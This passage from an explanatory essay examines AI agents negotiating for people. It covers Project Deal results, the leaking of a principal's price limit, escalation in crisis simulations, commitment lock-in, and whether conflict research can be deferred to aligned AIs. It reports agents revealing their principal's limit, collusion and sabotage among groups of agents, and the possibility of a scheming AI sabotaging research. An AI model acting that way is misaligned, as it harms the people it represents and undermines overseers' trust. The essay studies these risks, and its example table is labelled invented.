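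Liu used a simple rule-based program to measure the loss from that last mistake. When the program did not state its limit, it gained 70% of what a faithful agent could have gained above the limit. When it added one sentence stating the limit, it gained nothing, because the other side offered exactly that amount and went no higher.

The other side in these tests followed a script that always exploited a revealed limit, and Liu notes that today's AI opponents often fail to do so. The models also had little or no chance to reason before answering, so they might do better in normal use. But the task wasn't impossible. The rule-based program, which had some inside knowledge of how the scenarios worked, succeeded faithfully 92% of the time. Liu also tried better prompts and a safeguard in the code on one model, and neither helped much. So a principal whose AI gives away her limit may not be able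 to fix the problem by telling it to stop.

### Would people notice a bad agent?

If people could tell when an AI represented them badly, they could replace it. Anthropic asked participants in Project Deal to rank the results of all four runs without telling them which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, which is not far from what chance would produce. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

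Anthropic takes this to mean that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings fit that reading well. The rankings are weaker evidence because the sample was small. Even if 70% of people in general preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. People were also ranking whole collections of purchases and sales, and someone might reasonably accept a worse price for an item they liked more.

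Still, it is understandable that people wouldn't notice. The seller who got $38 for her bike had no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Participants in the study did eventually see all four results, which is more than a real customer or a government would see. One man could spot his agent's mistake at once because it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but most bad deals are less obvious.

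A government would know that talks had failed but might not know why. If A's AI reports that B refused every reasonable offer, A's minister can't easily tell whether B was stubborn or her own AI bargained badly. She might then blame B and choose an even tougher agent for the next dispute. She could judge her AI better from regular tests against a standard opponent, like Liu's, than from her own satisfaction.

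### From bicycles to wars

These experiments show that a model's design can change who gets what, even when the goal stays fixed. They provide much less evidence that design causes conflict. In Project Deal, two people whose agents couldn't agree kept what they had. Nobody could threaten to destroy an item, and no agent could lock itself into a price.

The AIs' main fault in trade may be that they agree too readily. Liang and Xu cite research by Kirshner and colleagues, who found that AI agents were more inclined to agree than people, which wasted less but may have led to less equal deals. Yet Payne's simulated leaders escalated constantly and never made a concession. The studies used different models, but the incentives also differed, since Payne's game rewarded escalation and a market rewards closing a deal. A model's behaviour in trade therefore seems a poor guide to how it would act in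 a crisis. The trading experiments also don't show what would happen if both principals made their AIs tougher to get better terms.

Stakes can also change which features of an AI matter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) examined hiring negotiations between a person and an AI. When the stakes were lower, transparency about the AI's reasoning could help the two find mutual gains, but it could also expose the AI's strategy and damage the person's trust. In simulations, the simulated person's personality dominated the results, while in studies with real people the AI's traits mattered more. Experiments that replace real principals with simulated ones are far cheaper, but they could give the wrong answer about whether the person or the model matters more.

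Larger groups of AIs may also behave in ways that tests of pairs don't reveal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents, and warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might add up to bad results for everyone.

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 already have successors, so the $27 gap on the bike is mostly of historical interest. Liang and Xu tested models from roughly three generations and expect some of the broader patterns to last even as the results for particular models go out of date.

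### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would vary the people, the models and the ability to make commitments in the same experiment. Pairs of people could divide $100, with each side receiving $30 if the talks fail. Each person would explain once what they want, and every model would then bargain for them many times. In some of these rounds, the model could make a demand that neither it nor the person could withdraw.

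The same pairs should also bargain without AI, both with and without a way to lock in demands. *Strategic Tradeoffs* already makes a similar comparison, giving people, language models and mathematical agents the same preferences. Researchers could add the arrangements in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AIs that propose moves for a person to approve, AIs that criticise the person's own proposals, and AIs that decide alone. According to that paper, there is little experimental data on AI help in settings where one person's choices affect what others can get.

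The main result would be how often talks fail. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | No commitments | Demands can be locked in |
|---|---|---|
| People bargaining for themselves | 4% | 6% |
| Model 1 | 3% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 4% | 25% |

Most experiments on AI trading so far belong in the first column, and anyone who tested only that column would conclude that the model hardly matters. The second column would be strong evidence against the reduction claim, because the same people with the same aims would lose far more often with Model 2 than with Model 1 or on their own. If the failure rate for people bargaining on their own also rose to 25%, the cause would be the power to commit, regardless of who used it.

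Researchers could then divide the total variation into parts:

total = people + model + commitment + combinations of these + chance.

The combinations matter most, because a model might be dangerous only when it can commit, or only when it works for a certain kind of person. But each share depends on the range of people and models in the study, so the researchers should report the failure rates too.

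They would also need to separate people's aims from their skill at writing prompts. One way is to have the same interviewer write everyone's instructions and compare the results with those from people's own prompts. Before seeing the outcome, each person should state which deals they would have accepted and whether they would have approved of locking in a demand. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell an unwanted failure from a gamble the person was willing to take.

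Failures may be rare, so such a study would need many negotiations. It would take roughly 1,100 independent negotiations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%. AIs can run that many cheaply, but researchers would learn little about people in general from a thousand negotiations for the same ten people. They could also repeat the experiment with $10 and $1,000 at stake. If Model 2's failure rate differed sharply between those amounts, neither rate would be a sound basis for guessing how it would behave in a war.

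## Can the research wait until aligned AIs can do it?

An aligned AI could probably design that experiment, run it and analyse the results much faster than people could. So someone who rejects the reduction claim, and agrees that an AI's design can cause a war, might still see no reason to work on the problem now. A commenter on Critch's 2021 essay argued roughly that once each AI is aligned with its own user, people can ask these AIs, even uncooperative ones, to design cooperative AIs. The commenter added that uncooperative AIs have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that other AIs will do the same. The commenter thought it plausible that solving alignment would be enough, but wanted more research on the question.

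The argument for waiting is stronger if later AIs can do research much faster than humans. Suppose they can do ten years of human research in a month. Someone who spends this year on bargaining theory then saves the AIs about three days. That person could have spent the year on alignment, which the plan to leave the research to aligned AIs depends on.

Three days matter only if something irreversible could happen during them.

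### Would uncooperative AIs change themselves?

In the surprise-attack game, peace is worth 50 to each side, war is worth 30, and being the only one attacked is worth 0. An AI that always attacks, facing a rival that can read its program, might switch to Tennenholtz's program, which keeps the peace only with an identical program. If the rival has also switched, the AI gets 50 instead of 30. If the rival still attacks, the AI attacks too and gets 30, as before. Switching doesn't lower the AI's payoff in either case, so even a 5% chance that the rival has switched makes it worthwhile.

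This depends on the AI reading its rival correctly. If it mistakes an attacker for a cooperative program, it does not attack and loses 30. With a 5% chance that the rival has switched, the average gain from switching is 1 (0.05 × 20), and the average loss is 28.5 (0.95 × 30) times the share of attackers the AI misreads. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the AI misreads less than about 3.5% of attackers. If the chance that the rival has switched is 50%, the AI gains as long as it misreads fewer than two thirds of them. So the first AIs to switch need the most reliable inspections, and they will probably have the least research to draw on.

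*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that cooperation is unlikely to come with capability, because AI research mostly produces agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, even though deploying an agent changes the world it acts in. For example, A's AI might learn from old records that B usually gives in to threats. If A deploys it and it threatens B every week, B has a reason to build an AI that never gives in.

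This is a reason to expect some very capable AIs to be uncooperative. They might still be able to design a cooperative successor if asked, because an AI can understand cooperation well without being cooperative itself.

### What might happen before anyone asks

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons not to leave everything to later AIs. Developers might lock in early designs that are bad at making commitments or disclosing private information. A conflict might break out before AIs have done the research. Work on conflict today also makes overseers more likely to ask their AIs for help with it.

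Even if AIs do the research quickly, it may come after the decisions it was needed for. Suppose A builds its defences around an AI whose promises B can't check. A year later, a research AI invents a design that B could check, but A needs three years to replace the old system. If A is also growing stronger, B may attack during those three years, as in the earlier example of preventive war.

Faster research doesn't necessarily solve this, because AI may speed up weapons development and military planning too. Locking in a demand is also much easier than working out whether doing so is wise. A short program can be written to reject anything less than 60 units forever, with no model of bargaining. The case for working now is therefore strongest if states give AIs the power to make binding commitments before they have AIs that can advise them well on using it.

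A defender of the deferral argument can reply that governments would be foolish to do this. In the 2021 discussion, one participant found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over military decisions to such incompetent systems. He expected that an AI powerful enough for leaders to trust it with launching nuclear weapons would be reasonably good at forecasting a catastrophe and would warn them. He also thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI. If he is right, research on bargaining between AIs can wait, and the more urgent work is diplomacy between their developers.

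### Would an obedient AI raise the problem itself?

If an intent-aligned AI knew that its way of bargaining might start a war, it would presumably tell the minister, since she would want to know, but the danger is that neither of them is aware of the risk.

Another participant in the discussion suggested how this could happen. Leaders see an AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it is just as good at handling a military crisis. The AI also overestimates itself and sincerely recommends a hair-trigger commitment. Competition discourages everyone from testing it properly. If the leaders do discover its weakness in time, it may be because researchers have already built realistic simulations and tools for inspecting how the AI thinks about its rivals. In that case, the leaders can safely defer the remaining research only because researchers did some of it early.

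How the minister words her request matters too. If she asks her AI to lock in a demand for 60, it can obey at once or first point out that B may be about to do the same. DiGiovanni's proposed tests for rash commitments include cases where the user explicitly asks for the commitment. He also wants to know whether a model looks for relevant information before a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools.

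An intent-aligned AI might do much of a company's technical research and still lack the judgement to give good advice about war. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AIs good at programming, where a test can show within seconds whether the code works. Nobody can check advice about a once-in-a-century commitment that quickly.

DiGiovanni expects similar trouble in handing his own research to AIs. Current models help with some conceptual tasks, and he thinks the range may grow quickly. But it is hard to know which tasks to trust them with when checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing one. He and his colleagues are developing a benchmark that would test, for instance, whether a model can reproduce unpublished results or tell an important objection from one that only sounds plausible. For now they plan to keep it private, because they worry that offering it to AI companies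 as a training target could advance AIs' conceptual reasoning in general.

Some mistakes may persist however much research AIs do. Suppose an AI plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. On one view of rational choice, it should cooperate because the copy will make the same choice. On another, it should defect because its choice can't cause the copy to do anything. DiGiovanni cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the claim that an AI's attitudes on such questions are not self-correcting. An AI will tend to assess the arguments by standards it already has, so if it is asked to settle the question later, it may just repeat whatever view its training happened to give it.

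All this assumes that alignment succeeds. If it fails, there may be no trustworthy AI to do the research. Clifton and colleagues suggest that fairly coarse changes to training data might still make a misaligned AI less spiteful or risk-seeking, but developers would have to make those changes early in training.

### Bargaining over how to bargain

Torges has a more fundamental objection to deferral. In the earlier case where war would cost A 20 and B 40, A's AI thinks it is fair for A to get 60, while B's AI thinks an even split is fair. They can try to agree on a standard, but each standard favours one side, so choosing between them is another bargain. Any rule for choosing between standards will favour somebody as well, leading to what Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down".

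The regress shows that intelligence alone can't guarantee a deal, but not that failure is likely. The AIs disagree over 10 units, and the two sides would lose 60 between them in a war. They could toss a coin to choose between the standards, which would give A 55 and B 45 on average. B's AI might object that an even coin gives A's standard too much weight, but war would leave B with only 10. People settle many disputes this way without first agreeing on a theory of fairness.

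Torges concedes that many advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to work out a rule that both sides can accept, but he worries that training won't necessarily produce such AIs. An AI that has already locked in the 60/40 standard can't be persuaded to abandon it, so the regress matters most when combined with lock-in. Whether an AI is open to persuasion depends on choices its developers make before it can advise anyone.

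The regress also applies to people. If two developers try to choose a common standard for their AIs, they too have to bargain about who benefits. Torges accepts this, but he thinks developers today will find the bargaining easier because they know less.

### Is it easier to agree in ignorance?

Suppose there are two possible rules. Each gives one side 60 and the other 40, and having no common rule leads to a war worth 30 to each. An AI that knows which rule favours its side has 20 units at stake in the choice. A developer that doesn't know which rule will favour its side expects 50 from either, so it cares only about reaching an agreement. Even if it is 55% sure that one rule will favour it, it expects 51 from that rule and 49 from the other, so it has little reason to risk a war over the difference.

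Torges adds that people tend to fear losses more than they value equivalent gains, which should make them keener to avoid a catastrophe than to win a larger share. He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young on negotiators who don't know what the best possible deals are. They have to explore the options and may miss a deal that would have been better for everyone, but they are less likely to get stuck fighting over the most favourable terms.

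However, today's developers may not be ignorant enough about which rule will favour them. A company or country with a clear lead can guess that a rule rewarding strength will. If it is 90% sure, it expects 58 units from that rule and 42 from the other, and this difference of 16 is nearly as large as it would be if it were certain.

AIs could also use their ignorance of the future to reach agreements. Two AIs that can't predict which side will be stronger in thirty years could agree on a rule for disputes that far ahead. The advantage comes from making the agreement before anyone knows who will benefit, and people have this advantage only because they can act sooner.

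An agreement made in ignorance still has to last. Torges expects agreements on compatible systems to be largely self-enforcing, since either side would hurt itself by abandoning the common rule alone. But he notes that if developers keep releasing new versions, each may hold out for a better rule next time. In the example, B could refuse the rule that gives it 40, giving up 10 in the hope of getting 60 in later disputes. That would be reckless if the first refusal could lead to nuclear war, but it might be tempting in a series of minor trade disputes.

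If one developer is far ahead and releases its AI first, others can design theirs to be compatible with it. In a close race, each developer may settle its design before seeing the others'. Developers therefore most need to coordinate early in a close race, which is also when they are under the most pressure not to slow down.

### Sorting the work

Whether a question can wait depends on what people will have to decide before AIs can answer it.

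| Kind of work | Example | When people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How views about rational choice affect AIs' willingness to accept safe Pareto improvements | Often later, because AIs could redo it |
| Design choices | Whether rivals can check an AI's commitments | Before the AI becomes hard to replace |
| Measuring current models | Whether a model recommends irrevocable demands | Before principals rely on that model |
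| Instructions for overseers | When an AI must ask before committing | Before the AI can negotiate alone |

Some theoretical work can't wait for aligned AIs, because its results affect when to act. DiGiovanni hasn't ruled out that the incentives to accept a safe Pareto improvement are weaker when one side commits first. If they are, a government that waits for a better theory may lose the chance to use it.

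Measurements go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and doubts that they will reveal much about future AIs. He still thinks the practice is worthwhile, partly because concrete examples could persuade safety teams at AI companies to act. Instructions for overseers take less work and are easier to revise. A government could tell its AI to list the alternatives before locking in any demand, and drop the rule later if it proved useless.

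It is hardest to tell whether design choices can wait, because acting early can also cause lock-in. Torges wants developers to make their AIs compatible before they know who would gain. They can't write a standard of fairness directly into an AI, because current training methods leave such standards implicit in what the AI learns. He suggests that they could instead share instructions for the people who give feedback during training, run tournaments between their AIs before deployment, or even build a single AI together. But if they chose a bad standard at that stage, later AIs might be stuck with it. He also suggests that regulators might require developers to test each new AI against existing ones, but this has a similar problem because it would encourage developers to rush to be first.

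To keep options open, DiGiovanni wants to ask AI companies for easy changes that would let later AIs adopt safe Pareto improvements, without pushing for difficult or far-reaching changes to training. This avoids choosing a standard too soon, but it does less to prevent two companies from building AIs with incompatible standards. Which approach is better depends partly on whether Torges is right to doubt that the AIs would resolve the incompatibility by talking to each other.

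Clifton and colleagues (2022) advise giving low priority to questions that people can safely defer. They tentatively favour research on how AIs should bargain, aimed at stopping intent-aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic decisions. DiGiovanni, a co-author, follows much the same principle in his 2026 agenda, which covers only safe Pareto improvements. The agenda prioritises testing current models and studying what could rule out such improvements over theoretical questions that seem less urgent or harder to answer.

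The agenda also includes preparing now to defer research to AIs. DiGiovanni and his colleagues plan to collect well-defined questions for AI assistants, along with examples of arguments that look convincing but contain subtle errors. DiGiovanni is not very worried that a scheming AI would sabotage this research, because safe Pareto improvements should benefit the AI as well.
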